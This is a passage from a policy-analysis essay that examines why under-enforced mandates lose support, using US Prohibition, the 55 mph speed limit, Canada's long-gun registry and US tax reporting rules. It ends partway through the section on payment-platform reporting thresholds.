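The proxies are imperfect. Cirrhosis deaths drop soon after heavy drinkers stop, but can take years to rise when people start drinking more. Arrests also depend on how the police treat drunks. Later work raised doubts about how much of the initial fall was due to Prohibition. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans made little difference to cirrhosis death rates, and that earlier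 federal policies may explain part of the decline before 1920. Congress had banned distilling for drink in 1917, as a wartime measure.

There is also some evidence that early bans restricted supply. García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, estimated that the alcohol market recovered to 60 percent of its earlier size, close to Miron and Zwiebel's figure. In a supplement to the paper, García-Jimeno found that between 1911 and 1919, drunkenness arrests fell in cities already under prohibition when neighbouring states went dry, presumably because smugglers had fewer places to buy liquor. A typical increase in the share of a state's border with dry neighbours reduced arrests by about 10 percent of their average, but the effect was much weaker in a smaller sample of 66 cities.

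If consumption did stay a third below its old level, the ban partly worked. But some prominent people thought it had failed, including John D. Rockefeller Jr., a former supporter of Prohibition, who wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that drinking had generally increased. A mandate that partly works can therefore lose support because people think it has failed completely.

### The Wickersham Commission's advice

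By the end of the 1920s, the federal government had set up the Wickersham Commission to study enforcement. After 18 months, the commission concluded that neither observance nor enforcement was adequate. Violations had been fairly cautious at first but grew quickly after 1921 as sellers became organised. By the time the authorities studied the problem properly, there was "a strong and growing public feeling of the futility of the law". This directly supports the second step in the chain, from evasion to a sense of futility.

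The commission also described people who had changed sides, as the claim about capacity gaps predicts. Many supporters of the amendment had wanted to close the saloons, where brewers pushed sales and local politicians did business, but did not object to moderate drinking. They went along with the ban for a while and then turned against it.

Their reasons only partly fit the claim, because enforcement itself did much to turn them against Prohibition. Agents carried out illegal searches, relied on informers and sometimes shot people. Enforcement was also unequal. Working men lost their beer, while wealthier people could still get good whisky and drink it at home or in their clubs. The capacity gap may have made some of this worse, since badly trained agents under pressure to produce arrests had reason to cut corners. But enforcing total abstinence effectively would also have required searching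 many homes and vehicles.

Despite these findings, the commission opposed both repeal and legalising light wine and beer. It asked for 60 percent more agents, twice as many investigators and a substantially larger budget. When Hoover (1931) sent the report to Congress, he praised the commission's determination to preserve the gains of Prohibition.

Some members thought that the amendment was unenforceable and wanted to revise it immediately, while others wanted to try better enforcement first. They agreed that any revision should give Congress the power to regulate or prohibit alcohol, instead of writing a ban into the Constitution. One member, Henry Anderson, wrote in a separate statement that the country had "prohibition in law but not in fact".

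Federal enforcement was improving by then. The civil service rules had raised the quality of the staff, and in 1929 Congress had increased the maximum fine for a first offence of illegal sale from $1,000 to $10,000. Repeal followed less than three years after the report, when federal capacity was no longer at its lowest. State cooperation, however, was getting worse.

### Learning what enforcement costs

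García-Jimeno offers the most developed explanation of how experience with enforcement could lead to repeal. In the model, a city's residents differ in their moral views about alcohol, which hardly change, but their beliefs about how much crime Prohibition will cause can change quickly.

Each city chooses how strictly to enforce the ban, based on what its residents want. Stricter enforcement can lead to more violence, for instance because it drives out small sellers and leaves the market to criminals who settle disputes by force. Residents see the homicide rate and revise their beliefs. If the rate is higher than they expected, more of them want weaker enforcement, and the city's policy changes. Even someone who still thinks drinking is wrong may decide the ban isn't worth the violence.

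García-Jimeno estimated this model on data about homicides, drunkenness arrests, police spending and alcohol laws in 66 cities from 1911 to 1936. According to the estimates, enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15 percent. Cities adjusted their enforcement as residents learned about this harm, which allowed the alcohol market to recover.

In a 2011 draft, García-Jimeno found that almost everyone had started out too optimistic about Prohibition's effects on crime, whatever they thought of alcohol. In the draft's simulation of a less optimistic public, cities enforced the ban less strictly and had fewer murders, but public opinion changed more slowly because residents saw less of the harm.

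The 15 percent estimate depends on the model. In the simpler regressions in the supplement, homicide was about 2.3 per 100,000 higher in a city's ninth year under prohibition, but the margin of error included no increase. The police share of city budgets grew until about the twelfth year, so cities weren't simply cutting police spending, though the totals don't show how much was spent on liquor cases. Evidence from after 1933 is consistent with the model. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, linked the return of legal alcohol in a city to a 14.7 percent lower homicide rate.

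In this account, residents turn against the ban because enforcing it does harm, and the authorities then enforce it less, so part of the capacity gap is a result of lost support rather than its cause. Lost support can't explain the whole gap, since the federal government had too few agents from the start. But the account suggests that more money for enforcement could have increased opposition, at least in cities where the extra enforcement led to more violence.

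### Did the Depression cause repeal?

Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), argue that Congress repealed Prohibition because it needed the money. For several decades before the First World War, liquor taxes provided about a third of federal revenue. The income tax, introduced in 1913, was bringing in almost two-thirds by 1918. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, when it could see that it would no longer need the liquor taxes.

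Then the Great Depression cut people's incomes, and real income tax receipts fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal partly to raise "a proper and needed revenue". In February 1933, Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition. Liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 percent in 1936.

Boudreaux and Pritchard also point out that unenforced laws often stay on the books. Nobody gained much from repealing laws against adultery, so several American states still had them in the 1990s, although hardly anyone enforced them. If voters had merely been tired of Prohibition, Congress could have stopped paying for enforcement. But it couldn't openly tax a trade that the Constitution banned, so it had to repeal the amendment to get the revenue.

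The timing of repeal favours this explanation. Congress was still increasing penalties in 1929, nine years into a visibly failing policy, and few people called for outright repeal before 1930. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House of Representatives said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken "at least ten years" longer. He was describing his own campaign after the fact, so his estimate is weaker evidence than what Congress did.

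The fiscal explanation fits the 1920s much less well. New York, Montana and Wisconsin repealed their enforcement laws before federal income tax receipts began to fall in 1931, and doing so didn't let them tax liquor legally. A shortage of federal revenue also doesn't explain why former supporters changed their minds. The learning account fits these events better, although New York's repeal came so early that it may mostly reflect the ban's having never been popular there. Boudreaux and Pritchard themselves accept that public sentiment helped repeal along. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and a budget shortfall seems unlikely to have produced those majorities if most voters had still supported Prohibition.

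Partisan turnover and legal defects explain less of the repeal. In the House, 69 percent of voting members in each party had supported the Eighteenth Amendment. Repeal drew more support from Democrats (85 percent) than from Republicans (55 percent), but it won a majority of both. The outgoing House, elected in 1930, voted for repeal, although its members already knew that the Democrats had won the 1932 election. The Supreme Court had upheld the Volstead Act's strict definition of intoxicating liquor, so no court ruling forced Congress to act.

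Most plausibly, weak and heavy-handed enforcement eroded support for Prohibition during the 1920s, and the Depression then gave Congress a reason to pursue repeal by reducing government revenue. Without that fall in revenue, the ban might have stayed in the Constitution for years while going unenforced in much of the country. The Wickersham Commission thought this was already happening in 1931, when it described the situation as "virtual local option".

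## The 55 mph national speed limit, 1974–1995

Congress had little leverage over states that stopped enforcing Prohibition. When it imposed a national speed limit half a century later, it tied the rule to highway money, which every state wanted.

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and fuel ran short. The following January, Congress passed a law to save fuel by limiting traffic to 55 miles per hour (about 89 km/h). The federal government had no highway patrol, so the law relied on the states. It barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving federally funded highway projects in any state with a higher limit, and by March 1974 every state had adopted 55. Traffic deaths fell by about 9,100 that year, and Congress soon made the limit permanent, mainly for safety.

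The threat covered only the legal limit, which federal officials could verify by reading a state's laws or road signs. In July 1986, Nevada briefly posted 70 mph on a stretch of Interstate 80. The Department of Transportation threatened to cut off $85 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Court Backs U.S. on the 55-M.P.H. Limit*. Nevada backed down, unlike the states that later refused a federal identity standard, and then challenged the law in court and lost.

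### Targets for drivers

Getting drivers to obey the signs was much harder. Before 1974, engineers usually set a limit that about 85 percent of drivers already kept to, so only the fastest had to slow down. The new limit required the average driver to slow down too. In *55: A Decade of Experience* (1984), a study requested by Congress, the Transportation Research Board counted one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road with a 55 mph limit.

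At first, governors only had to certify that they were enforcing the limit. The Secretary of Transportation thought this left his department "virtually powerless to achieve compliance", according to *Speed Limit 55*, a 1977 General Accounting Office (GAO) report. GAO also warned in the report that withholding highway money could backfire by making the states resentful.

Congress set numerical targets anyway. A 1978 law required states to get at least 30 percent of drivers on 55 mph roads to obey the limit in 1979, and the target rose by ten points a year to 70 percent in 1983. A state that fell short could lose up to 5 percent of certain highway funds in the early years and up to 10 percent later. By 1981 many states clearly could not keep up, and Congress fixed the target at 50 percent. The table compares the targets with the Transportation Research Board's figures for what the states recorded.

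| Year | Target in the 1978 law | Target after the 1981 change | Drivers obeying, average of states | States where most drivers were speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 30% | 30% | n/a | n/a |
| 1980 | 40% | 40% | 51% | 23 |
| 1981 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 21 |
| 1982 | 60% | 50% | 47% | 30 |
| 1983 | 70% | 50% | 46% | 37 |

Part of the drop in 1982 came from changes in how states measured speeds. Even so, 37 states missed the relaxed target in 1983 on their raw figures, and all 37 passed after adjusting them.

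### States as their own judges

The states measured speeds themselves, and federal rules let them correct the results. The largest correction was for faulty speedometers, which might lead some drivers to speed without knowing it. Under a formula that California devised and most states adopted, a state could leave out half of the drivers recorded between 55 and 60 mph. In 1980, 61.7 percent of California's drivers exceeded 55 mph and 27.4 percent exceeded 60. Subtracting half of the difference, about 17 points, lowered the official figure to 44.5 percent, and California passed.

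But some drivers with faulty speedometers also stay under 55 while believing they are speeding, and the formula left them out. If speedometers are as likely to read high as low, these drivers roughly offset those who speed without knowing it. The Transportation Research Board concluded that there was no reason to adjust for speedometer error.

States could also subtract a margin for sampling error, which made it easier to pass with fewer monitoring stations. Virginia, with about 36 stations, could have passed with 57.7 percent of its drivers speeding, while Texas, with about 100, would have failed at 53.3 percent. Federal officials had originally told states to add stations until their estimates were more precise, but dropped the requirement because of the cost.

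GAO's *Highway Safety* (1988) reports that most of the monitoring sites its auditors visited in six states followed the guidelines. But one in New York was in a residential area with speed limits of 30 mph or less, where a 55 mph sign was hidden behind a tree. In Vermont and Maine, federal officials had earlier caught state police parking patrol cars at monitoring sites during measurements, and threw out the data.

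Maryland's experience shows why a state might focus on how it measured speeds. In 1985, its police wrote about 182 speeding tickets per mile of 55 mph road, roughly 12 times the national average, but the state still missed the target. It then drew a new sample of roads, with federal approval, and moved ten monitoring sites to account for congestion and hills, and it met the target the next year.

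The federal department therefore had a capacity gap even though it received detailed figures every year, because the states controlled the evidence.

### Token fines and a token penalty

Several state legislatures showed their opposition by cutting the fines for speeding. Nevada replaced a fine of up to $500 with a fee for wasting energy, which came to $15 with court costs and applied to drivers who stayed within the state's old speed limit. Arizona charged $15 for driving at up to 65 mph, and Nebraska charged $10. Oklahoma kept such violations off drivers' records, where insurers would have seen them. Some officers did not issue even the small fines. "We don't write energy wasting tickets," a Nevada sheriff said, according to the News & Review's *A return to fast*.

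The effect of low fines on speeding is less clear. The Transportation Research Board found that 73 percent of drivers on rural interstates exceeded 55 mph in both the states with the weakest penalties and those with the strongest. Police in the states with weak penalties also wrote about twice as many tickets per mile driven. More patrols slowed traffic, but usually only until a day or two after they left. When California paid for some 40,000 extra patrols on busy interstates in 1982, the share of weekday drivers who were speeding fell only from 78.2 to 74.7 percent.

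The federal government was reluctant to punish the states. In 1983, President Reagan's aides were looking for ways to relieve the states of the limit. Repeal seemed "difficult, if not impossible", so they asked whether the Secretary of Transportation could impose a token penalty on states that failed to enforce it. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, objected in *National Maximum Speed Limit* (1983) that this would defy the intent of Congress and might not survive in court.

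Twelve states faced sanctions between 1978 and early 1988, but none lost money until January 1987, when the department withheld $510,000 from Arizona out of a possible $5.1 million or so. Arizona's governor said he was delighted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Arizona $510,000 for Not Enforcing 55-M.P.H. Limit*. Two consumer groups had sued the department a few months earlier to make it withhold money, so it was under pressure from both sides.

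### Slower traffic despite mass violation

Most drivers on the fastest roads broke the limit, but they drove more slowly than before. The average speed on rural interstates fell from 65 mph in 1973 to 57.6 in 1974, and had risen only to 59.1 by 1983. Speeds also became more uniform, which makes driving safer by reducing overtaking.

The Transportation Research Board estimated that the limit prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974 and 2,000 to 4,000 in 1983, or 4 to 8 percent of road deaths in that year. It saved a little under 2 percent of highway fuel. It also added about a billion hours a year to Americans' time on the road, or about seven hours for each highway user.

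The estimate of lives saved is rough, partly because the fuel shortage also kept people at home in 1974, and cars, roads and emergency care were improving. For 1983, the board started with its 1974 estimate, subtracted 20 percent because speeds had gradually risen and 23 percent because crashes had become less deadly, then added 24 percent for the growth in traffic. The 20 percent was the midpoint between no loss of effect and a 40 percent loss. Still, independent studies using different data also found a large fall in deaths in 1974 that less driving could not explain.

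Compliance rates did not reflect this benefit, as in the earlier example of a proportional fine, because a driver who had slowed from 70 to 59 mph was still a violator, just like one doing 80. Police and courts usually tolerated an extra 5 mph, and most drivers thought they should. In 1979, 72 percent of drivers on rural interstates exceeded 55 mph, but 68 percent kept to 60 or below.

For the first ten years, widespread speeding did little to turn the public against the limit. In Gallup polls, support stood at 73 percent in 1974, 81 percent in 1980 and 76 percent in 1982. In a 1980 survey, only 4 percent of respondents thought the police enforced the limit too strictly, while 44 percent thought they were not strict enough. Many people evidently supported the limit and still drove at 60. The second step of the claim, that evasion leads to a sense of futility, therefore fits this case much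 less well than it fits Prohibition.

### The 1987 exception for rural interstates

Western politicians were the most important opponents of the limit. By 1986, eleven western governors had petitioned Congress for repeal, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit*, which also argued for repeal. Members of Congress proposed a narrower change that would let states post 65 mph on interstates outside towns. The House rejected it in August 1986 but approved it 217 to 206 in March 1987, according to *Speed Limits for Motor Vehicles* (Segal 1987). Reagan vetoed the highway bill containing the change because he thought it spent too much, and Congress overrode him. Within a year, 39 states had raised their limits.

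The timing suggests that the compliance test helped bring about the change. In May 1986, the department had warned Arizona and Vermont that they would lose money. California was barely passing and stood to lose as much as $30 million a year, the Los Angeles Times reported (1986). A higher limit would help such states pass, because the monitoring programme no longer covered roads posted at 65 mph, where traffic was fastest. Evasion gave state governments a reason to seek a weaker rule, but mainly because the federal government had begun to act on it. They had less to complain about while the department accepted their adjusted figures. GAO's 1977 warning about resentment was sound.

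Longer travel times offer a competing explanation. Rural interstates carried 19 percent of the traffic on 55 mph roads but had only 9 percent of the deaths. The Transportation Research Board estimated that the limit added nearly 100 years of driving time on these roads for each life it saved, about four times as much as on other roads. People in the Mountain West also did far more of their driving on rural interstates than people in the Northeast did. The exception's main sponsor in the Senate, Steve Symms, represented Idaho, where drivers stood to save time even though the state had never failed the compliance test and so had no penalty to escape.

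Speeding was also most common on rural interstates, so the choice of roads can't show whether Congress was responding to the burden of the limit or to the violations. Partisan turnover is easier to rule out as an explanation, because Democrats had just won back the Senate and controlled both houses when the exception passed.

Cheaper fuel probably weakened the limit but did not end it. GAO noted in 1977 that speeds had risen once people felt the energy crisis was over. Public support peaked in 1980, during a second oil crisis, and had fallen to 66 percent by 1986, when oil was cheap again. But by then the limit had outlasted the embargo by 12 years, because its supporters defended it as a safety measure.

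### Repeal in 1995

In 1988, the Reagan administration asked Congress to drop the compliance test, arguing that states would find new ways around any new formula. Congress instead tried to close the gap in enforcement capacity. A 1991 law required the department to make the states' monitoring uniform and have them place their equipment at random, according to the text published by Justia. The law also required a new compliance formula covering the 65 mph roads, as the department later explained in the Federal Register (1996).

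Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. Their platform had called for repeal as early as 1980, and many of the new members wanted to return power to the states. In September 1995, the House voted 313 to 112 against keeping the national limit. President Clinton's administration opposed repeal on safety grounds, but he signed the bill that November. His spokesman said that Congress might well override a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Signs Bill Eliminating 55 M.P.H. Limit*. The bill also released $6.5 billion in frozen highway money.

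The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the same bill ended federal pressure on states to require motorcycle helmets and put up metric road signs. Federal officials could easily check whether a state had a helmet law or metric signs, so a lack of enforcement capacity can't explain why Congress dropped those requirements. A general objection to federal mandates better explains both decisions and the repeal of the speed limit.

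The new majority probably determined when repeal happened, but the limit had also lost support among Democrats. Almost half of House Democrats voted for repeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanking the Nanny State*. In 1987, 206 House members had opposed even the exception for rural interstates. Years of routine speeding and the states' experience with 65 mph roads may have contributed to this change.

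The limit was still restraining drivers when Congress repealed it. In the 24 states that then raised their limits, deaths on interstates and freeways rose by an estimated 15 percent, according to a 1999 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study cited by Heavy Duty Trucking.

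## Canada's long-gun registry, 1995–2012

In December 1995, Canada's Parliament passed the Firearms Act, which required millions of gun owners to identify themselves and describe every gun they had. The American speed limit had required no such reporting from drivers. In 2012, Parliament repealed the registration requirement for ordinary rifles and shotguns but kept the rest of the act, so the case allows a comparison of repealed and surviving rules within the same law.

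Canadian law divides guns into three classes (Dupuis, Forget and Thibodeau, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-71*, 2018). Prohibited firearms include automatic weapons, small handguns and sawn-off guns. Restricted firearms include other handguns and some semi-automatic rifles. Most hunting rifles and shotguns are "non-restricted", and the dispute was about these long guns.

Under the act, every owner needed a licence by 1 January 2001, and every gun had to be on a federal list by 1 January 2003. Before issuing a licence, officials reviewed whether it was safe for the applicant to have a gun, and anyone who wanted to acquire more guns also had to pass a safety test. Each gun needed its own registration certificate, which was valid for as long as the same person owned the gun, according to the *Library of Parliament Legislative Summary of Bill To Abolish Firearms Registry* (2011). A licence lets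 the authorities keep guns from someone they consider dangerous, while a register helps them find out which guns a person has and who owns a particular gun.

Registration was new for most long-gun owners but not for handgun owners, who had been subject to it since 1934.

### The cost overrun

Before the act passed, the Department of Justice estimated that the programme would cost 119 million Canadian dollars over five years and bring in $117 million in fees, a net cost of about $2 million. By 2001–02, it had spent about $688 million and collected about $59 million after refunds, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The department expected to have spent at least $1 billion and collected $140 million in fees by 2004–05. These figures include licensing and handgun registration, although the political argument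 was often about the cost of "the registry".

Much of the overrun came from paperwork. The department had assumed it could process a licence for $5.50 and a registration for $4.60, but by 1996 it had raised its estimates to $23.75 for a licence and $16.28 for registering an owner's first gun. It had expected mistakes or gaps in 20 percent of licence applications and 40 percent of registrations. About 90 percent of the applications had them, so staff had to contact many more owners than planned.

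The department also built its computer system before the rules were final. By 1999 it had ordered more than 1,000 changes, and even a small change to a form could take three to six months and cost millions. In 2001, the government decided to replace the three-year-old system.

The act allowed provinces to refuse to administer the programme, and five did, so the federal government had to set up its own offices in those provinces. It also cut or waived fees to encourage people to comply. The department later concluded that the programme had shifted from its original focus on high-risk owners to controlling all owners and guns, partly because some of its partners regarded any use of firearms as a "questionable activity".

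The auditors' main criticism was that Parliament had not known any of this in time. The original estimate left out $126 million that the government had set aside for prisons and parole. Including it would have roughly doubled the estimate to $245 million. In May 2000, the department told a parliamentary committee that it had spent at least $327 million, but at about the same time it told the government that the total would exceed $1 billion. It never reported what the law cost provincial enforcement agencies, gun owners or dealers. It got about 70 percent of the firearms programme's funding through mid-year requests, compared with about 10 percent for its other programmes. The firearms requests came with little more than a one-line explanation.

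### Processing without verification

The department didn't know how many guns there were to register. It started with estimates of 7 million guns and 3 million owners, lowered them to 5.9 million and 2.2 million, and by 2001 had settled on 7.9 million and 2.46 million. Any compliance rate depended heavily on which estimate was used.

By 1999, only about 6 percent of the expected owners had applied for a licence, and less than 3 percent of the expected guns had been registered. The department foresaw a large backlog before the 2001 licensing deadline, so it simplified the forms, advertised heavily and issued temporary licences. Ramsey (2003) reported in the Vancouver Sun that about 500,000 people still had not registered their long guns in June 2003, after the original registration deadline. That was about a fifth of the estimated number of owners.

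The government asked for less information about each gun so that more guns would be registered. Officials registered guns from their owners' descriptions, without inspecting them. They planned to correct the records when a gun changed owners, with the help of about 3,000 volunteer verifiers. The volunteers needed only a gun licence and a three-hour training session, and they could verify their own guns. From early 2002 to the summer of 2003, the Canada Firearms Centre, which ran the programme, had no contact with them.

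*Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), a follow-up audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that verifiers had checked 27 percent of registered guns by October 2004. Almost 142,000 more were then checked for the first time when they changed owners. The checks led to corrections of the make on 12 percent of certificates, the firing mechanism on 9 percent and the serial number on 3 percent. Only 0.1 percent of the guns were in the wrong legal class. The registry was therefore quite reliable for determining what kind of licence an owner needed, but less reliable for identifying a particular gun.

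The easier forms did not remove the delays. In 2003–04, 45 percent of properly completed registrations took longer than the promised 30 days, although the Centre had told Parliament that it met this standard. The Centre also had little power to act on its own records. Between July and October 2005, it revoked 2,653 registration certificates because the owners' licences had expired, but it did not know what had happened to 62 percent of those guns. Only the police could seize the guns, and they did not have to tell the Centre when they did.

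Officials had eased a shortage of processing capacity by dropping much of the verification. The government received a large amount of data from the people it was supposed to check, as with American states measuring their own drivers' speeds.

### Provinces withhold their help

Alberta announced in September 1996 that it would challenge the law in court, more than two years before the first owner could apply for a licence under it. Five other provinces and two territories later supported the challenge. Several provinces argued that universal licensing and registration were an unproven way to reduce violent crime and beyond Parliament's powers. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the constitutional argument in *Reference Re Firearms Act (Can.)* (2000), so a legal defect can't explain the later repeal. The court held that the act was valid criminal law, aimed at public safety, and that both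 licensing and registration were necessary parts of it.

Opposition continued after the ruling, and some of it had little to do with a right to own guns. One critic said the money would be better spent on social programmes and women's shelters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Canadian provinces threaten to resist new gun law*.

Provinces could not block the law, but they could refuse to prosecute violations of it. In June 2003, Nova Scotia's justice minister said the province would refer charges over unregistered long guns to federal prosecutors, as it made no sense to "clog up the courts" with them (Government of Nova Scotia, *N.S. Transfers Firearms Registration Prosecutions*, 2003). The province would still prosecute people who used guns dangerously. Ontario took a similar position the same week, joining Nova Scotia and three western provinces, according to *Ontario Defies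 Gun Registry Law* (2003), a summary by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the American National Rifle Association. British Columbia became the sixth province to refuse, by Ramsey's count.

Opposition to the registry widened the gap between the mandate and the capacity to enforce it, as New York's repeal of its prohibition law had. The provinces that refused to run the programme also added to its cost, which gave opponents another argument against it.

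The federal government made concessions gradually. In December 2002, the justice minister promised to fix the programme's administration but kept its principles and the year-end deadline (openparliament.ca, 2002). By June 2003, the provinces were discussing a 1 July deadline. In 2004, the government abolished the fees for registering and transferring guns and capped spending on registration at $25 million a year. A new Conservative government introduced an amnesty for some long-gun owners in 2006 and extended it several times, by which point long-gun registration was partly inactive.

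### Repeal and the destruction of the records

The Conservatives introduced their first bill to end long-gun registration in June 2006, when they did not have a majority. Neither that bill nor a later one, C-391, became law. The party won a majority in 2011 after promising in its manifesto to abolish the registry. According to *Cooperative Federalism Divides the Supreme Court of Canada*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, the registry's critics by then included people who thought it penalised law-abiding hunters and farmers and others who were shocked by its cost.

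The Parliament of Canada's *Ending the Long-gun Registry Act* (2012) took effect in April 2012. Owners of long guns still needed a licence, and restricted and prohibited guns still needed certificates. The act also ordered officials to destroy the long-gun records as soon as feasible. A future government that wanted to restore the registry would have to collect the information again from millions of people.

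Quebec wanted to keep its residents' records and build its own registry. It won in a lower court in September 2012 but lost on appeal the following year. In *Attorney General of Quebec v. Attorney General of Canada, et al* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada voted five to four to uphold the order to destroy the records. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that ran the programme by then, had destroyed the other provinces' electronic records in October 2012. It destroyed Quebec's in April 2015.

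One copy of the database survived because of a separate dispute over a freedom of information request, filed in March 2012, shortly before the repeal took effect. The Information Commissioner, who investigates complaints about such requests, warned the government not to destroy records covered by the request. She later found that the RCMP had knowingly destroyed such records, and asked the Attorney General to look into possible obstruction. In June 2015, Parliament exempted the destruction from freedom of information law, retroactive to October 2011. Dupuis and colleagues describe a 2018 bill, introduced after a change of government, that proposed to undo that exemption and offer Quebec the surviving copy.

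### Quebec's own registry

Quebec adopted its own long-gun registration law in 2016, and it took effect in January 2018. Owners send in a form with their name, address and date of birth, the gun's unique number and the place where they mainly keep it.

Registration was slow at first. Individuals had 392,699 guns on the list in March 2019, 1,043,273 a year later and 1,292,230 in February 2026, according to figures from Quebec's public security ministry (Léveillé, 2026). The ministry (Ministère de la Sécurité publique, 2024) had aimed for at least 1.3 million guns by March 2021 and reached that total in October 2020. It counted 1,624,482 registrations between the start of the scheme and February 2024, a figure that probably also includes businesses' guns and some that owners have since removed from the list.

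The old federal list had about 1.6 million long guns in Quebec in February 2015. Quebec's registry appears to have reached a similar size, but comparing the two doesn't give a compliance rate, because some owners never registered their guns federally and people have bought, sold and scrapped guns since. The ministry says the number of long guns in the province is hard to estimate, partly because the federal repeal interrupted the count.

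Like the federal registry, Quebec's relies on owners to declare their own guns, but it has lasted. Registration was still mandatory in February 2026, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's page *Firearms registration*. The main difference is political. Quebec's government went to court to keep registration, which several other provinces had gone to court to stop.

### Police use and gun deaths

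Quebec's police queried the provincial registry 372,101 times in 2024, according to Boucher-Lafleur's *L'encadrement des armes à feu au Canada et au Québec* (2025), a research note for the province's legislature. Officers check it, for example, when they respond to domestic violence or when someone has barricaded themselves in a building. The count doesn't show how often a query changed what officers did or whether the records were right. Officers also can't safely assume that a house has no guns just because the registry lists none.

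Evidence that the federal programme saved lives is much weaker. In its reply to the 2002 audit, the Department of Justice said that officials had revoked 50 times as many licences from potentially dangerous people as in the last five years of the old system. Those revocations were a result of licensing, and would not by themselves justify registering guns. In 2006, the auditors noted that the Canada Firearms Centre had not shown that its work reduced deaths or injuries. A government evaluation had concluded that it was too early to tell.

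The provinces' claim that registration was ineffective was no better supported. The act brought in longer minimum sentences in 1996, followed by licensing and then registration, so a fall in gun deaths over this period would not show which measure caused it. The Supreme Court linked registration to safety by considering the law's purpose and design, without measuring its effects.

### Why only the long-gun list fell

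The table compares the three rules using the auditors' figures and Ramsey's. The number of long guns is the 2001 estimate of all guns minus the 1.2 million handguns and other restricted or prohibited guns on the older federal register.

| Rule | Coverage | Evidence on compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of owners | 2.46 million people | Almost 90% of owners in 2003–04, by official estimate | Kept |
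| Registration of restricted and prohibited guns | 1.2 million guns | About half not re-registered by 2006 | Kept |
| Registration of long guns | About 6.7 million guns | About 500,000 people late in June 2003 | Repealed |

Weak verification doesn't distinguish long-gun registration, which Parliament repealed, from the rules it kept. The register of restricted and prohibited guns survived despite a serious verification problem. The act required owners to register these guns again by 2003, but years later about half of the guns on the older register were still missing from the new one. Some may no longer have existed, since a 1994 study had found many of the old records outdated or wrong. Licensing also survived and seems to have worked better, although the Centre stopped publishing its compliance estimate because the underlying information was getting old.

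The cost overrun also can't explain why Parliament ended registration but kept licensing, because it affected both. The scandal probably made the registry an easier target, but by the time of repeal most of the money had already been spent, and the cap had limited what ending registration could save.

The smaller number of handgun owners helps explain why handgun registration survived, but licensing also survived, and it covered every long-gun owner. The demands on owners may matter more than their number. A licence required one application per person, renewed every five years, while registration required a certificate for each gun. Long-gun registration was also the least familiar of the three requirements, since Canadians had lived with handgun registration for six decades and with some form of gun permit since the 1970s. This fits Patashnik's view that people mobilise when a policy challenges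 existing arrangements they are attached to.

Party politics best explains the date of the repeal, because the Conservatives tried to end long-gun registration as a minority government and succeeded once they had a majority. It doesn't explain why the repeal lasted after the Liberals returned to power in 2015. They tightened other gun rules but did not restore the federal registry. Their 2018 bill required sellers to confirm a buyer's licence with the authorities and required shops to keep sales records for at least 20 years. A parliamentary committee added a clause stating that nothing in the act permitted or required the registration of non-restricted guns. A national freeze on handgun sales began in 2022, and Parliament wrote it into law in December 2023, according to Éducaloi's *Gun Control*.

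## American reporting rules for small payments and company owners

Canada's registry relied on gun owners to describe their own guns, but a tax authority can often get information from someone other than the taxpayer. Employers report the wages they pay, banks report the interest they pay, and the authority compares these reports with people's tax returns. This third-party reporting is verification in the strict sense, because the taxpayer doesn't control the evidence.

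Congress extended third-party reporting to very small payments in 2010 and again in 2021, and later reversed both extensions. In 2021 it also created a register of company owners based on companies' own declarations, but the Treasury later exempted almost all of those companies. Congress or the Treasury reversed each of the three rules before most of the people it covered had to comply, so widespread evasion can't have caused the reversals.

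### Business purchases, 2010–2011

American businesses already had to report payments of $600 or more a year to independent contractors. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended this requirement to purchases of goods and to payments to corporations, starting in 2012. A plumber who paid a wholesaler $700 for pipes would have had to get the wholesaler's tax number and send a form to both the wholesaler and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

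Small businesses objected to the paperwork, and Congress repealed the rule in April 2011, before anyone had filed a form under it. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives, but Democrats still controlled the Senate, and President Obama signed the repeal. The expected burden therefore explains this reversal better than a change of government does.

### A lower threshold for payment platforms

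Companies that handle payments for other businesses also report to the IRS, using Form 1099-K, beginning with payments made in 2011. A bank that processes card payments for a shop must report the shop's card sales from the first dollar, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 190, the “Saving Gig Economy Taxpayers Act”* (2024), a paper by the congressional staff who estimate the effects of tax bills. But payment apps and online marketplaces had to report a seller only if the seller received more than $20,000 in a year from more than 200 transactions. A dealer who sold 150 watches for $90,000 through a marketplace could therefore go unreported.

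Platforms could have reported smaller sellers voluntarily, but Tax Notes (2021), a tax publication, explains that any platform that did would probably have lost some sellers to rivals that didn't. A mandate removes this problem by binding every platform.

In March 2021, the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law passed by Democrats, lowered the threshold to $600 with no minimum number of transactions, starting with payments in 2022. The new threshold matched the one for contractors whom businesses paid directly. Richard Neal, who chaired the House tax committee, told Law360 that he hoped the change would reduce underpayment of tax by some self-employed workers. John Yarmuth, who chaired the budget committee, said it was meant to clear up an ambiguity, not to raise revenue, but Tax Notes called revenue the chief reason for including it. The Joint Committee had estimated that the change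 would bring in $1.1 billion in 2023 and $8.4 billion between 2021 and 2031.

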